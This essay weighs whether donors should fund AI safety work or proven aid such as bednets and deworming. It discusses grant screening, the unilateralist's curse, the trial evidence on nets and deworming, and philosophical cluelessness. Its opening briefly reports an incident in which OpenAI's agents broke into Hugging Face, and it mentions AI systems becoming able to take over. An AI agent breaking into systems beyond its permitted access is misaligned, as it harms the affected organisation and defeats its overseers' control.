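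The case against funding evaluations and safeguards has become more persuasive since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Companies now have stronger commercial reasons to prevent such incidents, so a grant may only replace money that they would have spent themselves. The grant may also prevent a small, visible failure that would have frightened governments into acting before AI systems became able to take over. The second objection depends on accidents being alarming but containable, and nobody knows when they will stop being containable. These objections are a better reason to leave ordinary product safety to the companies than to oppose safety work.

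Grantees doing policy work can work directly against each other, which rarely happens in research. Some groups try to influence AI companies by cooperating with them, while others try to turn the public against them. If success for one group is a setback for the other, at most one of them is helping, and a funder that supports both is probably paying for some harm. Karnofsky adds a more mundane risk, that someone doing excellent safety work annoys the wrong person at the wrong time.

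People have warned advocates of a pause about backlash for years. Gabriel Alfour works with ControlAI, which campaigns for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) recalls that some people cited such risks and advised him to focus on present-day issues. He says they were wrong. In just over a year, ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign. This is decent evidence that talk of extinction doesn't put politicians off, at least in Britain, but it doesn't show that the rules would work or that a pause would come at the right time. The researcher Carl Shulman has argued that a pause would be worth much more later, and that a voluntary one now could use up the chance of a later one. Ngo doubts this objection and prefers the pause movement to most of the field, mainly for its courage.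 But he thinks its members don't distinguish reliably enough between policies that would concentrate power dangerously and policies that wouldn't.

### How funders screen grants

Most screening is done by people who read applications and raise objections. Linch tried to flag possible harm in any of the fund's proposals, including the alignment research that other managers evaluated, and found colleagues sensible about these risks. The flags were mostly about applicants' integrity or how they treated people, and may never have been about advancing AI capabilities. Linch thought the fund was more careful about capabilities than most large funders, but less careful than a donor with good judgement who cared only about that risk.

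One funder's objection may not stop a grant, because the applicant can ask another. When any one of several people can start a project, harmful projects tend to go ahead, because the person who most overestimates the project is the one who acts. This is called the *unilateralist's curse*. Suppose a grant would do net harm and each funder, judging independently, has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one. With *n* funders, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

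| Funders who consider the grant | At least one approves | At least two approve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | n/a |
| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% |
| 20 | 88% | 61% |

Requiring a second funder to agree would greatly reduce the risk of funding harmful projects, but it would also stop some good ones. If each of ten funders independently has a 30% chance of recognising an unusual but excellent proposal, the chance that at least one funds it is 97%. If two have to agree, the chance falls to 85%. Whether the requirement is worthwhile depends on how much harm the bad grants do and how much good the excellent ones do.

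At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, advisers called recommenders and the donors whose money it distributes each estimate how much good extra money would do at each organisation. They discuss and revise these estimates before settling the grants. The fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* explains that the process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone likes. This is a sensible way to find neglected projects, but it does nearly the opposite of guarding against the unilateralist's curse. The discussion offers some protection, because an enthusiast hears the objections before the money goes out. Jaan Tallinn has remarked that uncertainty about whether a grant would do good or harm keeps coming up in the discussion, which suggests that people do raise objections. But the donors can also make grants that the process didn't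 endorse.

Many funders know each other, read the same essays and share the same blind spots, so their judgments are less independent than the table assumes. This makes one funder less likely to approve a project that all the others would reject, but it also makes a second opinion less valuable. Coefficient Giving is so much larger than the rest that its own mistakes may be a bigger danger than the curse. A funder can guard against the curse by asking who has already turned a project down and why. But Linch's fund sometimes had good reasons to help applicants find money elsewhere, and introduced them to other funders when legal or publicity concerns prevented it from making a grant itself.

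Outsiders can check a funder's reasoning only if they can read it. In *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, one speaker argues that Coefficient Giving stayed on course in the past only because many of its staff published their ideas, and complains that they have completely stopped. That is an exaggeration, since Bergal's essay first appeared on a blog where she and other Coefficient Giving grantmakers publish their thinking. But her essay mostly makes the case for her team's work. She discusses harm in a short appendix, where she mentions Sam Bankman-Fried as a substantial negative. She says there that she won't cover most of the arguments that the field's overall effect has been bad.

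### Ngo's norms and the problem of incentives

Ngo doesn't trust the usual method of estimating what one more grant or job would change. He compares it to buying shares in a bubble, expecting to sell before the crash. Many people are making the same calculation, and together they inflate the bubble. In *What just happened?* he proposes three norms to replace this method.

- People should choose as if they were deciding for many others who think as they do. Someone who follows this norm can't justify joining a reckless company on the ground that another person would take the job.
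- They should say publicly which beliefs a decision depends on, and admit it if those beliefs turn out to be false or they change their minds. Ngo thinks that if Dario Amodei had publicly discussed his intention for Anthropic not to advance capabilities, employees and outsiders could have responded properly when it did.
- They should sometimes give up money, prestige or power. Ngo cites the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, which kept its research private by default because it might have helped people build more powerful AI.

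A donor could apply all three to applicants. The second is the easiest to check, because a grantee can state in writing at the start what would make it stop, and the donor can review that statement a year later.

Jan Kulveit, whose research group in Prague chose not to publish ideas for making language models more capable, objected that these norms require more sacrifice than most people can sustain. He used one of Ngo's examples of integrity, Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and then warned the public about it. People listened to Kokotajlo partly because he had worked there. Kulveit argued that a wiser Kokotajlo would never have joined, and that hardly anyone would have heard of him as a result.

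Kulveit also thought that incentives change what people believe. In his view, people who take a highly paid job that endangers the world gradually come to believe that it is harmless or even helpful, and hardly anybody knowingly accepts the danger for the salary. He thought intelligence doesn't prevent this, because clever people invent better justifications. He would rather change the incentives than rely on self-sacrifice.

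Ngo replied that he was trying to influence a few potential leaders, whose example would make restraint easier for others. He expected groups that give credit for restraint to do better in the long run, even if they stay small. He also accepted that the money and prestige he had gained from OpenAI were a reason to be more sceptical of him and his advice. His answer is reasonable for somebody starting a small research community, but less helpful to a funder with a billion dollars to distribute, which has to deal with ordinary applicants.

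Funders are well placed to act on Kulveit's objection, since they create many of the incentives he describes. They could pay people who turn down a company job, or support groups that withhold dangerous results. But anyone can claim to have withheld something. One commenter suggested that researchers publish a hash of an idea, a string of characters that reveals nothing at the time but can later prove what they had written. Another had considered this and concluded that showing an idea was good would take too much writing, and perhaps experiments. It may be easier for funders to count known harm against the people who caused it.

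### Whether screening answers the case for leaving

Screening can lower the chance of harm, but how much depends on the reviewers' skill. Suppose 30 of 100 proposals would do harm and 70 would do good. If reviewers reject 60% of the harmful proposals and 20% of the good ones, they approve 12 harmful grants and 56 good ones, so 18% of the grants they approve do harm. If they reject only 30% of the harmful proposals and still 20% of the good ones, that share rises to 27%, close to the 30% they would get by approving everything. No funder has published records that would show which case is closer to the truth.

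The average grant also matters less than the worst one approved. Reviewers have failed if they reject many mildly wasteful projects but approve one that starts a reckless company. The largest known risks, however, are now fairly easy to recognise. A funder that knows the history of OpenAI and DeepMind is unlikely to finance a new AI company without asking whether it might speed up the race.

Screening does much less to address Karnofsky's worry about effects that nobody has thought of yet, because reviewers can't reject a project for a reason they don't know. Linch guessed that people who wanted to be much surer of doing good for the long-term future would have to accept less than a thousandth of the expected benefit, and that even then it would be hard. A more careful AI safety fund therefore won't satisfy donors who can't tolerate odds anywhere near 51/49.

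If cautious donors leave, the field does not become any safer. The harmful grants in the unilateralist's example happen because somebody else approves them, and a cautious funder does not prevent that by withdrawing. The field loses that funder's support for good projects, along with an objector who might have changed the others' minds. This is a reason for cautious people with good judgement to stay. It applies less to a donor who contributes only money to a large fund and has to rely on its managers to know which grants to refuse.

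## What can go wrong with bednets and deworming

A donor who can't tolerate those odds may turn to proven aid, which is safe according to the argument's third premise. But bednets and deworming do go wrong. A programme can have no effect, help less than the donor hoped, or leave people worse off. Only the last is a backfire, and most published criticism of nets and deworming is about disappointing benefits.

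### The trials of nets

Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, has combined 23 randomized trials of insecticide-treated nets. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) relies mostly on the 12 that compared treated nets, or in a few cases treated curtains, with no nets. Five of these trials counted deaths among children under five. Where researchers handed out nets, 17% fewer children died, and the true figure probably lies between 11% and 23%. The nets saved between five and six lives a year for every 1,000 children protected.

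The trials counted deaths from any cause, so this result already includes some of the harm that nets might do, such as any deaths from fires they started. Most of the 23 trials assigned whole villages, rather than individuals, to receive nets or not. If the nets had merely driven mosquitoes from one house to the next, the village totals would have shown it.

The bednet trials are an imperfect guide to the effects of a net bought today. Researchers ran them between 1985 and 2002, usually re-treated the nets with insecticide every six months, and sometimes visited homes to check that people were using them properly. None of the 12 trials measured outcomes beyond two years, so they could have missed harms that take longer to appear.

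Later evidence is less rigorous but mostly agrees. *Net Benefits* (Lim, Fullman and colleagues, 2011) used household surveys from many countries and found that child mortality fell substantially as more families owned nets. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), provinces hold their net campaigns at different times. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* compares nearby households on opposite sides of provincial borders, where only one side had recently received nets. It found that the campaigns reduced malaria infections and child deaths. GiveWell has paid an independent researcher to repeat the analysis and is still reviewing the results.

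A trial of bednets in western Myanmar found about as much malaria in villages with nets as in those without, so the programme failed but didn't backfire. The main mosquito species there bites early in the evening, often before people are under their nets. GiveWell doesn't regard this as a major concern for Africa, where it funds nets.

### Resistant mosquitoes and weaker nets

Many mosquitoes have become resistant to pyrethroids, the standard insecticides on nets. GiveWell's calculation for Uganda shows how much protection this costs. It attributes 27% of a net's effect in the trials to the physical barrier and 73% to the insecticide, which now kills only about 38% as many mosquitoes in tests. A standard net therefore keeps this share of its original effectiveness:

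0.27 + 0.73 × 0.38 ≈ 0.55

If the insecticide no longer killed any mosquitoes, a net would still keep 27% of its effectiveness. Newer nets contain a second chemical that restores much of the insecticide's lost power. After accounting for insecticide resistance and these newer nets, GiveWell lowers its estimate of the nets' effectiveness by 11% in Uganda and by 4% to 33% across the countries it studied.

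Mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide has reduced the benefit of nets without making them harmful to the people who sleep under them. But handing out nets helps resistance spread, which makes other people's nets less effective. GiveWell adjusts for existing resistance, but not for what today's nets add to it.

Nets in Papua New Guinea became less effective even though, according to Stephan Karl (2026) in *World Malaria Day*, mosquitoes there have not become resistant. His team found that newer nets killed far fewer mosquitoes than older ones, and traced the decline to changes in manufacturing. Bloomberg reports that suspected malaria cases in the country fell from 1.7 million in 2010 to little more than half that by 2015, then rose again.

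The manufacturer, Vestergaard, confirms that in 2012 it changed the coating that binds the insecticide to its nets, when the industry was abandoning coatings made with PFAS, or "forever chemicals". The checks before delivery could miss the problem. According to James Cook University, where Karl works, they measured how much insecticide a net contained but not whether it killed mosquitoes, and the amount of insecticide turned out to be a poor guide to whether it did.

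Vestergaard maintains that the nets met the World Health Organization's standard. In a statement about Bloomberg's reporting, Vestergaard (2024) pointed to other possible causes of the rise in malaria, including changes in when mosquitoes bite and which species are present. GiveWell also doubted that the coating was the main cause, though the findings lowered its opinion of these nets, which made up about a fifth of the nets it had funded. Karl's tests are good evidence that the nets got worse, but much weaker evidence about how much of the resurgence this explains.

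If the nets did get worse, more people probably died than would have with the older version. But the effect of a donation depends on what people would have had without it. Compared with no net, a weak one still provided a barrier and some insecticide, so the donor bought less protection than expected. The donation would have done harm only if it had kept better nets out of the country, which is unlikely because the national programme handed out only this model until the end of 2019.

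### Ways nets could leave people worse off

In 2015 the *New York Times* described people in poor waterside communities who fished with their bednets instead of sleeping under them. A family that does this loses its protection from malaria but gains food. Its neighbours may be left worse off, because the fine mesh catches young fish before they can breed. GiveWell thinks the practice is uncommon, and cites surveys by the Against Malaria Foundation, its main grantee for nets, that generally found 60% to 80% of nets in use. The surveys are good evidence that fishing doesn't cancel the benefit against malaria, but they can't show how the remaining nets affect a fishery, so bednets could do more harm than good in some fishing villages.

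Nets have killed some people by catching fire. A hospital in Kampala admitted 45 patients with burns from bednet fires between 2008 and 2011, and 15 of them died. But fires would have to be extremely common to cancel the benefit of nets. GiveWell's figures for Uganda, $4.25 per net and about $5,000 per death averted, imply that roughly 1,200 nets avert one death. If that rate held everywhere, the 2.5 billion nets that manufacturers supplied between 2004 and 2021 would have had to cause about two million deaths to do as much harm as good. GiveWell reasonably assumes that governments or journalists would have noticed even a far smaller number of deaths.

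A more serious medical worry is that nets may only delay some deaths. People who survive repeated malaria infections become partly immune, so a child who has fewer infections because of a net may be more vulnerable later. Researchers followed up three of the five trials that measured deaths, and each time concluded that the children kept their advantage for several years.

GiveWell checked one of these follow-ups, from Ghana, and found it less reassuring than the researchers had. Among children under two when the trial began, those with nets had 16.4 fewer deaths per 1,000 during the trial but 5.4 more per 1,000 in the years afterwards. The later increase could easily be chance. If it is real, it cancelled about a third of the original gain, leaving 11 deaths prevented per 1,000. Researchers found no later increase in deaths in a different trial, which followed children for about eight years.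 GiveWell deducts 4% for lost immunity, which looks low if the Ghanaian result is right, but even a deduction of a third would leave a large benefit.

GiveWell's largest deduction is for displaced funding. In Uganda it estimated a 40% chance that another malaria funder would have bought the nets if the Against Malaria Foundation hadn't. The donation would then only free that funder's money for other work, which GiveWell considers about a fifth as valuable. A 40% chance of losing 80% of the grant's value gives a deduction of 32%. Elsewhere the figure ranges from 14% to 42%. GiveWell deducts about 0.2% for the other work that Ugandan government resources would have supported, because the government contributes only about $47,000 worth of staff time and other resources for each $1 million the foundation spends.

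A grant can still be good when the deductions are large. GiveWell's latest grant for the DRC provides $276 million for about 92 million nets, and GiveWell thinks people would have had half of those nets anyway. It still expects the grant to avert about 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100.

Displacement normally just reduces the benefit, because the freed money still does some good. It could do more harm than good if nets replaced something better. The Myanmar researchers concluded that nets would not be worth buying there if they took money from early diagnosis and treatment. David McGuire of the Innovative Vector Control Consortium told GiveWell that donors keep moving resources from spraying insecticide inside homes to nets, although malaria often increases when spraying stops. GiveWell had not examined this criticism in detail when it published its 2023 report. Of the problems with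 nets, this seems the most likely to leave a whole district worse off, though neither example shows that it has happened.

### How GiveWell adds up the side effects

GiveWell first calculates the cost-effectiveness of bednets from the trials, the cost of nets and some evidence that malaria in childhood lowers adult income. It then adjusts for effects this calculation leaves out. The table shows these adjustments for Uganda in 2023.

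| Effect | Adjustment |
| --- | --- |
| Less illness and anaemia, fewer stillbirths | +27% |
| Savings on malaria treatment | +20% |
| Several smaller additions | +12% |
| Extra nets going to areas with less malaria | −15% |
| Slower development of immunity | −4% |
| Differences between mosquito species | −2% |
| Total | +38% |

GiveWell then deducts 4% for weaknesses in the Against Malaria Foundation's monitoring and the 32% for displaced funding. Together these changes multiply the initial estimate by about 0.9 (1.38 × 0.96 × 0.68).

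GiveWell acknowledges that most of these percentages are rough guesses. It leaves out fires, fishing and allergic reactions because it expects their effects to be small, and it says it has not looked for critics of net campaigns, so it may be underestimating the harm. But the missing harm would have to be as large as the whole remaining benefit to reverse GiveWell's conclusion, which is very hard to believe for child deaths given the trial results.

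### Deworming, where the size of the benefit is in doubt

Intestinal worms can cause anaemia and slow a child's growth. Tablets kill many of them, but mass programmes also treat children who have few worms or none. Critics and defenders disagree about how much good these programmes do.

The case that deworming has a large benefit rests mainly on a trial in Busia, Kenya. From 1998, 75 primary schools began treatment in stages, so researchers could compare children in schools that started early with those in schools that started later. Assigning whole schools also let them look for benefits to untreated children, who pick up fewer worms when their classmates take the tablets. Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer reported in 2004 that treatment had reduced absence from school by about a quarter. Researchers then followed up with the children as adults, and SoGive, a group that evaluates charities,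 notes that those who had received more years of treatment earned "remarkably more" 10, 15 and 20 years later.

In 2015 epidemiologists published two reanalyses of the original trial. One corrected errors in the calculations and found that the evidence for benefits to more distant schools largely disappeared, though attendance at the treated schools still improved. The other used different statistical methods and also found better attendance, but the epidemiologists judged this evidence to be at high risk of bias.

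Cochrane's 2019 review of deworming combined about 50 trials, one of which covered a million children in India. It concluded that treating all children doesn't appear to improve their average height, haemoglobin, school performance or survival. Defenders of deworming reply that a benefit to some children can be hard to detect in an average. If one child in five has enough worms to matter and treatment adds a kilogram to that child's weight, the average rises by only 0.2 kilograms, which may be too little to detect in a small trial. This explains how a benefit could have gone undetected, but it isn't evidence that the benefit exists. The review also left open whether treated children earn more as adults, and those higher earnings account for most of deworming's value in GiveWell's estimates.

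GiveWell therefore discounts the Kenyan result heavily. The adult follow-ups show incomes about 10% higher, while GiveWell would have expected about 1% before seeing them. Its best guess is now 1.4%, only about 4% of the way from that expectation to the reported result. GiveWell also adjusts for children elsewhere having fewer worms. GiveWell (2017) described dividing the effect by roughly ten for this reason and by another ten out of caution, leaving about a hundredth of it. Even so, GiveWell said in the same article that it regretted relying on a single study.

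GiveWell wrote in 2018 that the evidence on deworming's long-term effects came mainly from this one series of experiments (quoted in the Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay*). According to Miranda Kaplan, a communications associate at GiveWell, the institute later persuaded GiveWell that the income gains probably shrink over time, which changed GiveWell's overall view by about 10%. She said deworming was still, in some places, among the most cost-effective programmes GiveWell knew of, but that GiveWell was less certain of it than of its top charities. In a separate analysis of the Kenyan data, the institute found no significant effect on happiness.

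These disputes are about whether deworming does a lot of good or hardly any. SoGive comes closest to describing an economic harm, suggesting that dewormed workers may gain partly at the expense of people who compete with them for jobs, whom it calls "economic losers".

After allowing for this and some smaller changes, SoGive still rated deworming at 6 to 10 times as cost-effective as giving people cash.

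The known side effects of deworming tablets are mostly mild and brief, such as nausea, stomach pain and headache. Small children can choke on a whole tablet, so health workers should crush it for them. Drug resistance is a bigger concern. Worms in sheep and cattle have become widely resistant to the same family of drugs, and treating millions of children could make human worms resistant too. Widespread resistance would make the drugs less useful to children with severe infections, who need them most. Doctors have not yet seen resistance on that scale in people, although a single dose already works poorly against whipworm.

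The size of deworming's benefit is therefore uncertain, but there is little risk of harm. Suppose each dollar has a 10% chance of producing $20 worth of benefit and a 90% chance of producing ten cents' worth. The average benefit is $2.09, but the donor will probably waste most of the money. The safety programme in the first section's example was more likely to succeed, but it also had a 40% chance of raising the risk of catastrophe, so better evidence could show that the donation did damage rather than just being wasted.

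Donors who fund deworming already accept a high chance of achieving almost nothing, so they can't consistently reject AI safety just because most of its grants fail.

### What keeps the downside small

Before donors paid for billions of nets, researchers tested them in many places and could count infections and deaths within a year or two. Funders can still check the results. GiveWell compared its predictions for earlier campaigns in DRC with a national survey and found that malaria infections had fallen about as much as predicted. The survey data also showed that more than 80% of babies slept under a net just after a campaign, about 50% two years later and roughly 20% after three. Most countries replace nets every 36 months, but DRC aims for 30, and GiveWell is now paying to replace them every 24 months in up to five provinces. An AI safety funder has no comparable way to check whether a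 grant is working.

Donors can also stop funding nets. A net lasts about two years, so a mistaken campaign soon ends on its own. But stopping can do harm, because malaria may return to people who have less immunity than they would have had without nets. Stopping may not undo insecticide resistance either.

The checks have gaps. Karl's team published its findings on the nets in Papua New Guinea in 2020, eight years after the coating changed. GiveWell (2026) says there is still limited evidence on how long the newest nets provide protection, and it is funding research on this. Organisations that deliver nets often monitor their own work. GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium — Additional M&E for ITN campaign in Ondo, Nigeria* (2026) says GiveWell may move to outside monitors to reduce bias. Neither trials nor monitoring would reveal much about effects on population size, animals or the distant future.

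Aid can do great harm when these protections are missing. From the 1970s, UNICEF helped Bangladesh install wells so that people could stop drinking surface water, which spread diarrhoea. Much of the groundwater contained arsenic, which has no taste and can take years to cause cancer or heart disease. Standard water tests at the time did not cover arsenic, and officials did not confirm the contamination until 1993. By then, families and private installers had put in similar wells across the country. Allan Smith and two colleagues estimated in 2000 that 35 to 77 million people were at risk. Maria Argos and colleagues later attributed about a fifth of deaths among the people they studied in one district to arsenic in well water.

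The wells were cheap, popular and meant to save children's lives, but for about twenty years nobody tested them for arsenic. They probably also prevented deaths from diarrhoea, so their total effect is hard to judge, but they did poison people. The third premise is therefore well supported for nets and fairly well supported for deworming tablets, but a donor can't extend it to aid in general.

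## Whether the long-run effects of aid are just as uncertain

The bednet trials measured only what happened within about two years. A child who survives may live another sixty years, have children of her own and affect thousands of other people, and no trial has measured all of these effects. Over centuries they could be much larger than the benefit to the child, and they could be bad. A donor who chooses nets to avoid uncertainty about whether a donation does more good than harm may therefore still face it.

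Philosophers call this problem *cluelessness*, meaning that we have no adequate basis for judging whether an action's total long-run effects are good or bad. It casts doubt on the third premise, because the worst plausible outcome of donating a bednet may not be small if we count effects over the next few centuries.

### Unknown effects that cancel on average

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, retells a story about Johann Kühberger, who reportedly said he had once saved another boy, Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube. If the story is true, the rescue had terrible consequences. But Kühberger had no reason to let the boy drown, because nothing he knew made the boy more likely to start a war than to prevent one.

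The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), calls this kind of ignorance simple cluelessness. In her example, somebody helps an old lady across the road. This delays a few other people by seconds, changing when some of them conceive and therefore which children are born. One of those children might have a murderous dictator among their descendants. But it is exactly as plausible that walking past her would lead to the dictator, so we should give the two possibilities equal probability, and they cancel out in the expected value of helping.

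Even when an act's side effects are expected to cancel out, their actual total can be much larger than its intended benefit. Suppose an act has a guaranteed benefit of one unit and 10,000 independent side effects, each equally likely to do one unit of good or one unit of harm. The side effects will typically add up to around 100 units in one direction or the other, so the chance that the act turns out well overall is only about 50.4%.

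Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act will turn out better than another. Holden Karnofsky's "worse than 51/49" odds may therefore not be unique to AI safety. A donor who refuses to fund it only because the odds of turning out well are close to even would also have to refuse to fund bednets and everything else. Donors can avoid this problem by judging acts by their average effect, which simple cluelessness does not change.

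The philosopher James Lenman objects that ignorance doesn't justify assigning equal probabilities. If all you know about a book is that its cover is a single colour, treating "red" and "not red" as equally likely makes the chance of red 50%, but treating ten possible colours as equally likely makes it 10%. Greaves accepts that the general rule fails, but she thinks a restricted version must be right for cases such as the toss of a coin you know nothing about. The two stories about the old lady are as closely matched as heads and tails.

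### Reasons on both sides

Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for cases where we have particular reasons to expect an act's indirect effects to be good, different reasons to expect them to be bad, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Her main example is donating to the Against Malaria Foundation.

Saving a child adds one person to the population, and that person may have children. But parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer. Mogensen reports that the Gates Foundation thinks preventing child deaths now makes populations smaller. Many studies find that births fall enough to offset the lives saved, while others find a smaller drop.

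Even if researchers settled that question, they would still have to decide whether a larger population is good. More people put more strain on natural resources and wildlife, but they also have more ideas. Michael Kremer found that larger populations have historically had faster technical progress. Some philosophers think an additional life worth living is good in itself. Greaves also mentions the concern that foreign-funded health services may weaken political pressure on governments to provide their own.

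Farmed animals raise a similar difficulty, sometimes called the meat-eater problem. Suppose a child saved by a bed net lives for fifty more years and eats four chickens a year. The donation then leads to about 200 more chickens being raised and killed. If those chickens live in crowded sheds and their suffering matters even a fraction as much as a person's, it could offset a good part of the benefit to the child. These figures are invented, and the real number would depend heavily on how rich the child's country becomes, because people usually eat more meat as they get richer.

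Saving children could also reduce animal suffering. If it lowers the birth rate enough, there will be fewer people to eat meat. Farms also take land from wild animals, and some people who worry about animal suffering think that most wild animals have short and painful lives. If they are right, more farmland could reduce suffering overall. A donor who gives animals no moral weight can ignore these effects, but one who counts every being that can suffer has no obvious way to work out the total.

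Unlike the harm from net fires, the effects on population and animals could be as large as the benefit itself.

### Using a range of probabilities

One way to represent this sort of ignorance is with *imprecise probabilities*. A person who can't justify putting the chance of something at 40% might say only that it lies between 30% and 80%, and treat every figure in that range as admissible, meaning consistent with the evidence. An action then has a range of expected values, one for each admissible probability.

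Mogensen compares the Against Malaria Foundation with Make-A-Wish, an American charity that arranges treats for seriously ill children. An average wish costs about $7,500, while GiveWell's 2018 estimate was that the Against Malaria Foundation could prevent a young child's death for just under $4,500. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) applies made-up numbers to Mogensen's comparison to show how quickly this seemingly easy choice can become hard.

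In their example, saving a child is worth 10 units and granting a wish is worth 1. Future generations gain 50 units if natural resources last and lose 100 if those resources run out. The chance of running out is 30% if the donor funds the wish, but between 30% and 80% if the donor funds nets, because nets might increase the population. The expected value of funding the wish is therefore 1 + 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 6 units. The expected value of funding nets depends on which probability the donor uses.

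| Chance that resources run out if the donor funds nets | Value of the nets | Value of the wish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 15 | 6 |
| 36% | 6 | 6 |
| 50% | −15 | 6 |
| 80% | −60 | 6 |

Mogensen then applies the *maximality rule*, which permits any option unless another is better on every admissible probability. Nets are better than the wish at 30% and worse at 50%, so the donor may choose either.

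Mogensen argues that even a tiny change in the chance of human extinction can outweigh a donation's immediate effects. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that lowering this chance by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, because so many people could live in the future. By that estimate, raising the chance of extinction by less than a billionth of a percentage point would outweigh the 67,000 lives that GiveWell expects its latest DRC grant to save. Nobody can rule out that nets raise or lower the chance by that much. Mogensen concludes that a donor who follows the maximality rule and cares equally about everyone, now and in the future, need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation to Make-A-Wish.

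He expects the same to hold for projects aimed at the long-term future, including efforts to make people aware of the dangers of AI, because there is so little evidence that they work. So the maximality rule leaves donors free to fund either proven aid or AI safety, and doesn't support the case for preferring proven aid.

Mogensen says he can't prove that the range of reasonable probabilities is wide enough to support his conclusion, and relies on intuition instead. He doesn't claim to have shown that funding bed nets is no better than granting wishes. He is also "inclined to believe" the usual charity rankings, but doesn't know how to defend them without understating the uncertainty.

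### Whether the rule is too permissive

The maximality rule can lead people to turn down a certain gain. Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow is somewhere between 10% and 90%. One bet pays $15 if it stays dry and costs $10 if it rains, and another does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But each bet alone has an expected gain at some probabilities in that range and an expected loss at others, so the rule lets a person refuse them one after the other.

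Mogensen knows of this objection, which comes from the philosopher Adam Elga, but thinks the alternatives have problems too. One alternative is to judge each option by its lowest expected value. In the table, this would mean choosing the wish, whose lowest expected value is 6, over the nets, whose lowest is −60. Mogensen thinks this rule is too pessimistic to be rationally required. He also likes that the maximality rule allows ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds.

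The range also has no clear edges, which is a worse problem. *defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* argues that probabilities become gradually less plausible instead of suddenly becoming inadmissible. In the table, nets beat the wish as long as the chance of running out of resources is below 36%. A donor whose range stops at 35% must therefore choose nets, while a donor whose range stops at 37% may choose any option. Nobody could give a good reason for ending the range at one of those figures rather than the other.

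The rule might also fail to condemn a charity that spread malaria. If we can't tell whether saving children makes the world better in the long run, we also can't tell whether letting more of them die makes it worse. Someone could still object that killing people is wrong, whatever happens centuries later. But a person who judges the charity only by its total effects can't make this objection, and many people will take that as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong somewhere.

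### Do long-run effects fade or balance?

The simplest reply to cluelessness is that the effects of an action shrink over time. Greaves rejects this because a delay of a few seconds can change which children are born, and therefore which descendants they have, so it affects more people in each generation. But her argument is mostly about effects that cancel out on average. The reply is stronger for effects with a predictable direction. For example, an increase in population might disappear within a century if later families have fewer children or if food and land limit growth anyway.

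Some effects can't fade, however. Extinction is permanent, and a political system that nobody can overthrow may be too. The reply works only if bed nets have almost no predictable influence on outcomes like these. That seems likely to most people, but even a tiny influence matters if changing the probability of such an outcome by a billionth of a percentage point can cancel the good done by a very large grant.

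The known benefit of aid would decide the matter if the long-run effects averaged zero, but the donor doesn't know that they do. Suppose nets bring a known benefit of 10 units and have long-run effects of either +100 or −100. If each is exactly 50% likely, the long-run effects average zero and the nets are worth 10 units. But if the donor can say only that the average lies somewhere between −40 and +40, adding the known benefit gives a range from −30 to +50, so the donor still can't tell whether the nets do good overall.

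This reply therefore depends on whether people should always settle on one best guess. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, treats the problem as one of fragile best guesses, which new evidence could easily change. Someone with a fragile guess has a strong reason to look for more evidence, but can still act on the guess in the meantime. Greaves concedes that a view like this may be correct. She also points out that people face the same kind of uncertainty when choosing a job or deciding whether to have children, and that most of them manage to decide.

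If donors go by their best guess, nets can again be a good choice, but so can AI safety. If donors can rely on a guess that saving a child does good in the long run, they can also rely on a guess that a grant will reduce the risk from AI.

### Setting aside the effects nobody can judge

Kollin and colleagues propose *bracketing*, which lets a donor keep the range of probabilities and still get advice. The donor sets aside the beneficiaries for whom it is unclear which option is better and decides based on the rest. In their example, one child gains 10 units from a bed net, another gains 1 from a granted wish, and the effect on future generations is unclear. The donor therefore sets aside future generations and chooses the nets.

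Considering people one at a time, and setting aside anyone for whom the better programme is unclear, can lead a donor to choose a much worse programme. Suppose programme A certainly gives Ann 1 unit and also gives 10 units to either Ben or Cara, depending on an event whose probability nobody knows. Programme B gives Ann nothing, but gives 20 units to whichever of Ben and Cara misses out under A. It is unclear which programme is better for Ben and which is better for Cara. If the donor leaves both of them out, only Ann counts and A looks better, even though B is certain to produce 20 units of benefit and A only 11.

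For this reason, Kollin and colleagues prefer to look for the largest groups of people whose total benefit can be compared. The donor can compare the total for Ann, Ben and Cara together, so this method favors B. If several such groups favor different options, the method doesn't settle which option is better.

Bracketing fits many people's belief that they shouldn't let a child die of malaria because of a guess about the year 2300. But it is not the same as doing the most good on average. It can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, although Kollin and colleagues argue that a suitable way of choosing avoids the usual problems with such cycles. It also requires a list of beneficiaries, which is hard to draw up when different actions cause different people to be born. Kollin and colleagues suggest comparing regions of space and time instead, so a donor would ask how much good happens in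 a given place and decade, whoever lives there. That makes the comparison possible, but nets benefit people rather than places, and it isn't obvious why a verdict should depend on how one divides up space and time.

### Whether bracketing favours aid

Farmed animals are a good test because a donor may know too much about them to ignore them. Suppose the donor is choosing between buying nets and keeping the money. The nets are worth 10 units to the child, and their effect on the far future is unclear and much larger than any other effect.

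| Range for the effect on animals | What the donor can judge | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −5 to −1 | Child and animals together gain 5 to 9 | Buy nets |
| −20 to −5 | The child gains and the animals lose, but the total is unclear | None |
| −30 to −15 | Child and animals together lose 5 to 20 | Keep the money |
| −20 to +5 | Only the child's gain is clear | Buy nets |

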